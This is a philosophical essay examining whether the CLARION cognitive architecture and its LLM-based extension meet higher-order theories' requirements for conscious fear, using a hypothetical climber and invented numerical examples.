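Shea's test for metarepresentation is quite strict. Common Currencies' *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post that defends his argument, quotes the requirement that "a representational property must figure in M's correctness condition or satisfaction condition", where M is the signal in question. The post illustrates this with a price tag. Remarking that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is about its form, whereas remarking that the price is lower than last week is about its content, and only the second remark is a metarepresentation. A prediction error passes the test because it is correct only if the expected reward differed from the actual reward by the amount it indicates. Shea thinks it also acts as an instruction to revise the expectation up or down.

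Even if the signal is described as being about the juice, which was better than usual, "usual" here means what the monkey expected, and the signal serves to correct that expectation. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, accept Shea's argument for a similar reason, which is that the corrections improve later predictions because the signal correctly measures how wrong the earlier one was. They extend the argument to every prediction error in predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and revises its models when the predictions fail. One critic of Shea's examples thinks the best cases are instead appraisals of whether a mental effort is worth making, as when someone decides that a sum is too tedious to do in his head.

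CLARION also has a prediction error, but uses it for learning in the action-centred subsystem (ACS). Suppose the climber's network gives reaching for a crack in the rock a value of 0.5. When she does, the reward plus the value of her new position comes to 0.8. The error is 0.3, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the network raises the action's value to 0.53. On Shea's test, a signal carrying that error would be about one of her own expectations. So CLARION may well contain a metarepresentation, but it concerns the value of reaching for the crack, not her fear, which is only one influence on the reward.

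This helps a higher-order theorist less than it seems to. Prediction errors of this kind occur in rodents and perhaps even in insects. If metarepresenting a state were enough to make it conscious, every expectation that a brain corrects would be conscious. If Pain and Mann are also right that the brain works by predictive processing, the predictions at every stage of vision would be conscious too. A prediction error evaluates an expectation without representing anyone as having it, unlike the thought "I am afraid", which represents the thinker as being afraid.

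### Testing the MCS one operation at a time

Four operations of the MCS involve drives or could do so. They compare as follows with the five requirements drawn from higher-order theories:

| | About the agent's own state | Attributed to itself | Asserted | Seems immediate | Affects belief and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal setting** | no | no | no | yes | changes the goal |
| **Reinforcement** | perhaps, but about the goal | no | perhaps | yes | changes the values of actions |
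| **Gain adjustment** | changes drives without describing them | no | no | yes | only through later behaviour |
| **Monitoring buffer** | yes for reasoning, unspecified for drives | no | perhaps | yes | yes, through ACS rules |

All four operations seem immediate, but so would a thermostat's, since the requirement only excludes conscious inference.

Gain adjustment looks like the best candidate because it acts on the drives themselves, but it doesn't specify what a drive represents. When the MCS sets the climber's avoidance gain to 0.5, the instruction specifies only how strongly the drive system should respond, so in Shea's terms it resembles the remark about the printer. It also applies to every avoidance drive, including sleep, rather than to her fear in particular.

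A small change would make it pass Shea's test. Suppose the MCS compared the strength of her danger drive with the strength the situation warranted, and lowered the gain in proportion to the excess. If the danger warranted only 0.5, the excess would be 0.32, and this figure would be correct only if her drive overstated the danger by that much. Sun, Wilson and Lynch describe the MCS adjusting gains in response to positive or negative affect, but they don't mention such a comparison.

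Reinforcement does better on Shea's test than one might expect, because a reward of 1 is correct if the present state satisfies the current goal, and whether a state satisfies a goal depends on the goal's content. Where the reward comes from a separate rule for each goal, we may not need to interpret it in terms of the goal's content, because the rule only has to match a goal and a state. That interpretation is more plausible if the module can evaluate goals for which it has no separate rule. Either way, the reward concerns her goal. In the version where the module also evaluates drives directly, it might register that her need for safety had been met, which isn't the same as registering that she was frightened.

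Wilson and colleagues describe the MCS as "action-centered", like the ACS, with decision networks at its bottom level. This suggests that most of its outputs are instructions, such as an instruction to adopt a goal. Instructions can succeed or fail, but they aren't claims. The monitoring buffer is the main exception, because it stores information for other processes to use.

None of the operations attributes a state to the climber herself. This may matter less than the table suggests. The MCS receives only her own drives, so it doesn't need a symbol to mark them as hers, and a theorist who wants only a thin "I" might accept that their ownership is implicit in how the system is connected. It would start to matter if she also tracked her partner's fear, because she would then have to represent whose fear was whose.

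### Does metacognition require concepts of mental states?

Sun, Zhang and Mathews took their notion of metacognition from Flavell, but there are other accounts. Nelson and Narens (1990) divide cognition into an object level, where ordinary remembering and reasoning happen, and a meta-level. They call the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level monitoring, and the flow of instructions in the other direction control. The MCS does both, since it receives drive strengths and sends back gains and goals.

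Their scheme has another principle that the MCS doesn't clearly meet. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, the meta-level contains a dynamic model, or mental simulation, of the object level. With such a model of her drives, the climber's MCS could predict that halving the avoidance gain would reduce her danger drive from 0.82 to 0.46. Sun's descriptions don't require the MCS to make such predictions. A trained network might halve the gain because doing so had worked before.

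In Flavell's tradition, metacognition means knowing about one's own mental states, so it requires concepts such as belief and knowledge. Proust argues instead that animals and young children monitor their own thinking reliably "without representing their own mental states as mental states", and calls this *procedural* metacognition.

One of the studies she cites, by Markus Paulus and colleagues, taught children aged about three and a half which animal went with which object. The children then tried to pick the right partner from four pictures. Their stated confidence was no higher for answers they remembered than for ones they didn't. But when they were right, they looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence on the rating scale. This suggests they were sensitive in some way to how well they had remembered, although they couldn't report it.

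Adam Kepecs and his colleagues found a similar sensitivity in rats. The rats judged which of two smells dominated a mixture, then had to wait several seconds for a reward, though they could give up at any point and start a new trial. Their waiting time reflected how likely they were to be right, and so did the activity of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps evaluate outcomes. The same mixture could lead to right and wrong choices with different levels of confidence, so the smell alone can't explain how long the rats waited.

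On Proust's view, the MCS can be metacognitive even though it works mostly at the implicit level, because procedural metacognition is implicit too. Shea, in later work on inference, agrees that procedural metacognition needs no concept of memory, belief or truth. But the higher-order theorist is looking for a state represented as a mental state, and procedural metacognition by definition doesn't represent states that way. Proust also takes cognitive activity to mean activity with an informational goal. Remembering where a toy is has such a goal, but being afraid of a drop doesn't, so it isn't obvious that monitoring a drive counts as metacognition on her definition.

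Proust connects monitoring with consciousness in another way. She follows the psychologist Asher Koriat, who holds that unconscious cues about how a task is going produce conscious feelings, such as a feeling of knowing the answer. On his view, these feelings have to be conscious to guide flexible decisions. If something similar happened with drives, the climber might feel uneasy without having any thought about her unease. That would be a theory of conscious affect, but not a higher-order one, because the feeling's role in decisions would make it conscious.

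Peter Carruthers, who also proposed the dispositional version of higher-order theory, is more skeptical of procedural metacognition. Carruthers and Williams (2019) argue that controlling a cognitive process is metacognitive only if the control "in some way, or to some degree, involves representing it". Carruthers explains much of the evidence from animals and children by what he calls basic questioning, a world-directed attitude such as curiosity. On this account, an infant who keeps searching a box wants to know where the toy is but doesn't need to represent her own ignorance. Critics reply that any mechanism that checks whether a first answer is good enough to act on is already metacognitive.

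Carruthers and Williams allow that the representation might be nonconceptual, a sort of perception-like monitoring or modelling of the process. So they wouldn't exclude the MCS just because it is implicit. Someone who required concepts would exclude most of it, because concepts in CLARION are chunks at the explicit level. Higher-order theories divide along similar lines. Rosenthal requires a thought, and a thought about fear needs some concept of fear. An inner-sense theorist doesn't require the concept, so could accept a network that tracked the climber's fear in its own format. But the network would still have to represent the fear, and the goal module gives little reason to think that it does.

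### What missing knowledge has that fear lacks

CLARION's simulation of missing knowledge is a much better example of self-monitoring. In it, the monitoring buffer registers uniformly low activation in the non-action-centred subsystem (NACS). Low activation is a property of the NACS, not of the river the agent is thinking about, so it is less natural to interpret the buffer's signal as information about rivers than it was to interpret the master thermostat's signals as information about cold rooms.

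It might still fail Shea's test, because activation is a property of how the system carries a representation, not of what the representation means. Koriat calls such cues "vehicle information", which includes how quickly an answer comes and how many alternatives are active. The Brains Blog's *How does metacognition work?* says the brain can likewise predict success from the dynamics of its own processing without inspecting any content.

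The next step in the simulation comes closer to representing content, because the agent has to pick out its own knowledge by subject to count its rules about long rivers. Together, the two steps amount to something like "I know about plenty of long rivers, and nothing I know indicates that this is one of them". The agent doesn't need a concept of knowledge to do this, so not everyone will accept it as representing a mental state, but its processing is clearly sensitive to what it knows as well as to what the world is like.

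Sun's group describes nothing this explicit for affect, probably because the MCS can use drives without keeping a separate record of them, appraisal in the NACS already recognizes emotion, and affect has no single variable to record.

Another reason may be that modellers tend to build what they have data to test. Metcalfe could compare students' feelings of warmth with whether they solved the puzzle, but researchers have no such check for fear. They can ask whether it was out of proportion to the danger, but people will disagree about the right proportion, and a climber who is terrified on a safe rope hasn't got anything wrong in the way a student with the wrong answer has.

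### Telling a reliable fear from noise

The four higher-order indicators that Butlin, Long and colleagues proposed for artificial systems don't require a thought about oneself, so CLARION might do better on them. But they mostly concern perception, and nobody seems to have published a check of CLARION against them either.

CLARION partly meets the first indicator, which requires perceptual content with more than one source, because a chunk can activate its features when the object is absent. But Sun's simulations usually start from features the modellers have already coded, so this isn't perception in a very full sense. CLARION also seems to meet much of the fourth indicator, a quality space in which similar things have similar representations, because its networks use continuous values and overlapping features. The fourth indicator also requires relatively few active units, which Sun's general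 descriptions of the bottom level don't specify.

The second indicator, monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise, matters most to Lau's theory, and CLARION does worst on it. The MCS filters information mainly by relevance, and a faint shape that might be a loose rock is highly relevant to the climber whether or not the rock is real. The buffer's relative strengths measure certainty, but they apply to conclusions in reasoning rather than to perceptions.

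Drives have the same problem. Suppose the climber is safely at home and vividly remembers a fall. CLARION lets remembered situations contribute to a drive's stimulus, so if the memory produces a stimulus of 0.9 and nothing else about her has changed, her danger drive will be 0.82, just as it was on the rock. The goal module treats the two cases alike unless other information about her surroundings changes the relevance of her goals. The kind of monitor Lau has in mind would mark her fear at home as the product of memory and her fear on the rock as a response to a real drop.

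The third indicator requires a general system for belief and action that tends to follow the results of this monitoring. CLARION has general systems for both, and in the simulation of missing knowledge, the result of monitoring does change the agent's answer. But CLARION has no monitor for perception or affect, so its beliefs have no monitoring results about either to follow.

### What an equivalent for affect would look like

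A modeller could give CLARION a record of affect without changing much else. It might work like this for the climber:

1. The motivational subsystem copies her danger drive, 0.82, into a new section of the monitoring buffer, together with her action potential and a marker for whether the threat is present or remembered.
2. The MCS compares the copy with the strength that similar situations have warranted before, say 0.5.
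3. If the excess is large, the MCS sets the goal "calm down", just as it sets a new goal when knowledge is missing.
4. An ACS rule reads the entry when someone asks her how she feels, as another rule reports warmth.

The copy matters because it can be wrong. Suppose an error puts 0.3 in the buffer while the drive stays at 0.82. She would probably still retreat, since the goal module uses the drive itself, but she would report that she was hardly frightened. If the drive were 0.1 and the entry 0.82, she would keep climbing but report terror. In both cases she would be mistaken about her own state but not about the rock, which would be a good reason to treat the entry as a representation of her drive.

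The entry would also lead to a testable prediction. Winkielman's masked faces changed how much people drank but not how they said they felt. To explain this in the extended model, the faces would have to alter a drive without updating its copy in the buffer. If faces shown for longer did update the copy, people's reports should start to match what they drank. A modeller could set in advance how strong a change must be, or how long it must last, to reach the buffer, and then check whether the same threshold works for fear.

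## Whether an emotion label can serve as the higher-order representation

The metacognitive subsystem (MCS) can respond to the climber's danger drive without any concept of fear. That concept is in the non-action-centred subsystem (NACS), which activates the chunk "fear" as an emotion label when it appraises her situation. The label is explicit, and she can report it. It is the closest thing in CLARION to Rosenthal's thought "I am afraid", but whether it is close enough depends on what it represents and how she arrives at it.

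### Three versions of the climber

Drives, affect and labels can come apart in CLARION. Imagine three climbers at the same point on the route, each with few good holds and so an action potential of 0.2:

- The labelled climber has a danger drive of 0.82 and strongly negative reactive affect, and her NACS produces the label "fear".
- The unlabelled climber has the same drive and the same affect, but nothing triggers an appraisal. She starts to move down while thinking only about her feet.
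- The calm climber has no sensitivity to danger, so her danger drive stays at its baseline of 0.1 and her affect is about zero. She still knows that falls from this height kill people and that she has few holds, and a rule in her NACS takes her from these facts to the label "fear".

If the label amounts to the thought "I am afraid", the theorists would reach these conclusions:

| | Labelled | Unlabelled | Calm |
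|---|---|---|---|
| **Rosenthal** | conscious fear | unconscious fear | feels afraid, although no fear lies behind the feeling |
| **LeDoux and Brown** | fear, if her knowledge of herself and of fear is involved | defensive reactions but no fear | possibly fear, though probably weaker |
| **First-order theorist** | conscious fear | probably conscious fear | a false belief that she is afraid |

First-order theories differ on whether the climber's unlabelled affect is conscious. Michael Tye's version requires a conscious state to be poised to influence belief. Her affect seems to meet this condition, because it would have contributed to an appraisal if one had taken place.

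The calm climber is the hardest case for higher-order theories. Based on drive strengths alone, her MCS would select retreat only about 2% of the time, compared with 87% for the other two. She labels herself afraid but has almost nothing else that goes with fear. Many people would more naturally say that she has misdescribed herself than that she feels afraid.

### Is the label about her or about the cliff?

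The rule that produces "fear" starts from severe harm, a high chance of that harm and little control, which are mostly facts about the cliff. Her own state comes in through the appraisal of relevance, which depends partly on reactive affect and partly on factual knowledge. Sun, Wilson and Lynch don't say how much each should count, though this determines how far the label tracks her state rather than the cliff.

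Suppose that the label appears when a score passes 0.6, and that the score is a weighted average of two numbers: the strength of the climber's negative affect, and how serious she knows the danger to be. The labelled climber has 0.7 and 0.9, and the calm climber has 0 and 0.9. A beginner who is terrified on a rope she knows to be safe has 0.7 and 0.1. With these made-up figures, the scores are:

| Weight on affect | Labelled climber | Calm climber | Beginner on a safe rope |
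|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| **0.5** | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| **0.9** | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

At a weight of 0.2, the label depends mainly on the cliff, so the calm climber gets it and the terrified beginner doesn't. At 0.9, it depends mainly on the climber's affect, and these results are reversed. At 0.5, it requires both the cliff and the affect. The description of appraisal as labelling "the felt affect" fits a high weight best. A modeller who wants the label to represent the agent's own state should choose a high weight, although the case of the calm climber would then hardly ever occur.

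Even a label that closely follows the climber's affect doesn't identify whose fear it is. The chunk "fear" might become active because she reads the word in a guidebook, sees her partner's hands shaking or wonders whether she is afraid. In the MCS, the wiring arguably determines whose state is represented, but it can't do so in the NACS, which she also uses to reason about other people. Activation alone also doesn't distinguish a belief from a passing thought.

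CLARION's format could represent the missing information. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* describes a chunk as a set of dimensions with values, so a chunk could include "person: self" as easily as "colour: red", although the published account of emotion doesn't require this.

### Does reasoning towards a label disqualify it?

Rosenthal excludes awareness that comes from conscious inference, such as "I could die here and I can't find a hold, so I must be afraid". Deliberative appraisal is a kind of reasoning and is largely explicit, so this exclusion might seem to rule out every emotion label as a higher-order representation.

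But an agent can reason with explicit symbols and rules without being aware of each step. On Rosenthal's theory, a step in reasoning is conscious only if the agent has a thought about that step. A climber may be well aware of the drop and her poor holds and then find herself afraid, with no sense of having drawn a conclusion. In that case, the label meets Rosenthal's requirement that a higher-order thought not rest on conscious inference.

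The agent may be able to reconstruct the inference afterwards. CLARION's explicit episodic memory records each time step, including which chunks were active and which rules the NACS applied. The climber could therefore recall that a rule about harm and control had led her to "fear". This wouldn't show that the inference was conscious at the time, just as working out why you took a wrong turn doesn't show that you chose it knowingly. The record is also interesting because it represents her own thinking, though it preserves much less about her drives, only a payoff that measures how well she satisfied them.

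Psychologists have argued for decades about how far people infer their own emotions. In a 1962 experiment, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer told students that they were testing the effect of a vitamin on eyesight, and injected them with either adrenaline or a placebo. They told some of the adrenaline group to expect trembling and a pounding heart, told others nothing, and described the wrong symptoms to the rest. Each student then waited with an actor who behaved either euphorically or angrily. Schachter and Singer expected students who couldn't explain their arousal to interpret it as the emotion the actor displayed.

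The results supported them only in part. In the euphoric condition, students who had not been warned reported a better mood than those who had, but not a significantly better one than the placebo group. Later studies gave less support. In 1979, Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo failed to produce euphoria with a similar procedure, and Christina Maslach found that unexplained arousal tended to feel unpleasant whatever the actor did. Rainer Reisenzein's 1983 review found no convincing evidence that emotions arise from labelling unexplained arousal. A weaker claim survived, that bodily arousal can intensify an emotion and that this depends partly on what people think caused the arousal.

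CLARION fits the weaker claim better than the original theory. Reactive affect is already positive or negative before appraisal begins, so the label can't turn the same affect into either joy or anger. It can still be wrong about the cause. A climber who blames the drop for a racing heart that really came from three cups of coffee will think she is more frightened than she is. She won't notice herself making this mistake, or she would correct it. So an inferred label can seem immediate, which is all that Rosenthal requires, and misdescribe her at the same time. (CLARION, which has no heart rate, couldn't simulate the coffee as it stands.)

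### Joining the label to the drive

CLARION divides self-knowledge awkwardly between two subsystems. The MCS receives each drive separately but has no words for them. Those words are in the NACS, which in the published account works from affect and action potentials and doesn't receive the drives.

Suppose the climber has promised her partner that they will finish the route, and her strongest drive is honour, at 0.82. Honour is an avoidance drive like danger, so it could produce the same negative affect. Given strongly negative affect and a long drop, "fear" is the obvious label for her NACS to choose. Her MCS has the drive strengths that would correct this label, with danger low and honour high, but they don't reach the process that chooses the word.

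If the monitoring buffer held a copy of each strong drive, the smallest further repair would probably be one new connection and one new kind of chunk:

1. The MCS puts the drive's name and strength into working memory, which the NACS can read.
2. The NACS uses this reading when it chooses a label, and builds a chunk with four entries: "person: self", "state: fear", "source: avoiding danger" and "strength: 0.82".
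3. The agent treats this chunk as a belief. She can report it, reason from it and give it up if the reading changes.

This chunk could be wrong about who is afraid, which emotion it is, which drive lies behind it and how strong it is. The calm climber could also correct herself, because a reading of 0.1 beside the label "fear" would let her conclude that the cliff is frightening but that she isn't frightened.

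The chunk would then largely meet Rosenthal's requirements. It is about her own state, attributes it to her and commits her to being in it, and she doesn't get it by consciously reasoning from her symptoms. Carruthers's dispositional theory would require only that the drive be ready to produce such a chunk. An inner-sense theorist might want a richer reading than one number per drive. Lau would want a mechanism that checks whether the signal is reliable, and that mechanism would need the copy to record at least whether the threat was present or remembered.

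LeDoux and Brown would still find much missing, because "person: self" is only a tag and their theory requires a body of memories about who she is. The chunk could link to her episodic memories and her knowledge of fear, but the theory also requires a further representation of the result. A first-order theorist would say that the addition improves her self-knowledge without changing her feelings.

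As with the tiny networks, one can object that this standard is too easy to meet, since a programmer could add a record of four entries in an afternoon. A higher-order theorist can reply that the entries matter only because of the drives, beliefs and actions they connect, but the answer then depends on how much of the rest of CLARION resembles a mind.

### What language models would take over

In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2024) describes Clarion_L, a version of CLARION that includes language models. One language model serves as the implicit level of the NACS, which provides intuition, and another as the implicit level of the action-centred subsystem (ACS), which provides instinct. Symbols and rules remain at the top level.

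In his 2025 specification, Sun extends this to the other two subsystems. A fine-tuned language model can calculate drive strengths, and others can set goals and evaluate how well the agent has satisfied its drives. The motivational subsystem and the MCS therefore keep their functions, but language models may perform much of the processing.

The new MCS can also reflect in words. After the agent completes a series of actions, a language model reviews the goal, situations, actions and rewards, and writes a comment on what went right or wrong, which the agent uses on its next attempt. A climber, for example, might tell herself to test each hold before trusting it. Such a comment is more articulate than anything in the original MCS, but it is about her performance, and the review reflects her drives only through the rewards. Sun's specification, which he describes as partial, doesn't include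 appraisal or emotion labels, although a language model in the NACS could easily supply both.

It is less clear what happens to reactive affect. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* still derives emotion mainly from drives and action potentials, and treats appraisal and metacognition as secondary. In the original model, action potentials come from Q values, but a language model that chooses an action by generating text provides probabilities instead. If every move open to the climber is bad, her action potential should be low, but it would look high if the least bad move had a probability of 0.9. Clarion_L would probably need a separate estimate of value to model reactive affect.

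### Asking the implicit level how it feels

The two levels of the new architecture communicate in ordinary language. The top level sends a written prompt to a language model at the bottom level and receives a written answer, which it can check, refine or reject. Sun compares this to an inner dialogue.

This looks like a natural way to get from an implicit feeling to an explicit label. The climber's top level could send the query "What am I feeling?" and receive the answer "fear". But it matters which language model produces the answer. The one in her NACS may have only a description of the cliff, from which it can infer what climbers usually feel. The calm climber gets the label in the same way. The model that calculated her danger drive is a better source, though it too might base its answer on the description rather than on the drive strength it calculated.

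The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* describes a language model that failed to explain how to plant four trees at equal distances from one another, assuming a three-dimensional space. When the prompt added that the task had a simple solution and asked for it in under 30 words, the model correctly placed the trees at the corners of a tetrahedron. Sun uses this example to show how explicit guidance can improve intuition. It is also a reason for caution about reports of feeling, because an answer about fear should depend much more on the fear than on how someone phrases the question.

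Killian and Sun tested another way of making implicit content explicit, in a paper that Hough and Sibert (2025) published in *Proceedings of ICCM 2025*. They tried to predict from 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays whether each writer was high in the personality trait openness to experience. Their bottom level was SBERT, a language model they consider too small to count as an LLM, followed by a small network that made the prediction.

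To extract rules, they hid a few words of an essay at a time and measured how much worse the network's prediction became. The phrases that made the most difference became rules at the top level. In one example, adding the rules increased correct predictions from 311 to 315 out of 494. The gain was below one percentage point in all three examples they report, which they chose because the rules had helped. They consider the results preliminary and the rules useful mainly for explaining predictions.

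For the climber, the method might yield a rule that connects "long drop below" with "afraid". This would help explain why her network produces the label, but the rule would be about drops in general, and she needs to represent how afraid she is now. The experiment doesn't test for such a representation either, since it predicts the personality of the essay writers and leaves out the motivational subsystem and the MCS.

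### Emotion words learned from human text

A Clarion agent with a language model could describe its fear far better than the original CLARION could. It might say that its stomach had dropped and that it couldn't stop looking at the ground. Such a description wouldn't necessarily mean that the agent felt anything.

One of Sun's arguments seems to encourage that conclusion. *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* argues that a system with a reasonably broad range of intuitive behaviour probably has intuition rather than merely imitating it. This is plausible for intuition, which we identify largely by what it does, such as producing quick judgements without deliberate reasoning. It is much less plausible for feeling, because people disagree about whether behaviour can settle whether a system feels. Sun doesn't extend the argument to feeling, and the same paper includes "not conscious"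 among the characteristics that language models share with human intuition.

The paper also gives a good example of how much a system can learn about experience from text. Sun cites a 2023 study in which Raja Marjieh and colleagues gave a text-only language model the numerical codes for colours and asked how similar the colours were. The correlation between its answers and people's judgements was between 0.6 and 0.9, but hardly anyone would conclude that the model had seen the colours. In the same way, a model could learn that dread is closer to fear than to boredom, and that people on cliffs say they are terrified, without being in any of these emotional states.

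A report is good evidence of a feeling only if the system would be much less likely to make it without the feeling. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that an agent can feel fear, and it would say "I'm terrified" at 95% of cliffs if it felt fear and at 90% if it didn't. The report then raises the chance to only about 10.5%. If the agent had never learned how people talk about fear, and would say something equivalent at only 5% of cliffs without the feeling, the report would raise the chance to about 68%. These figures are invented, but training on human text pushes a system towards the first case. Denials are no better as evidence, because a system trained to say that it has no feelings will say so whether or not it has them.

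The original CLARION has a similar weakness, but for a simpler reason. Its modellers write or train the rules that lead to the label.

A modeller could at least test whether an agent's emotion words depend on its drives. The modeller would lower the danger drive from 0.82 to 0.1, keep the description of the cliff the same, and ask the agent how it felt. If the agent still said it was terrified, its words would be about the cliff. If its answer changed with the drive, and the same happened for hunger, honour and loneliness, the agent would be reporting something about itself. A first-order theorist and a higher-order theorist could both accept that result and still disagree about whether the drive had felt like anything before the modeller asked.
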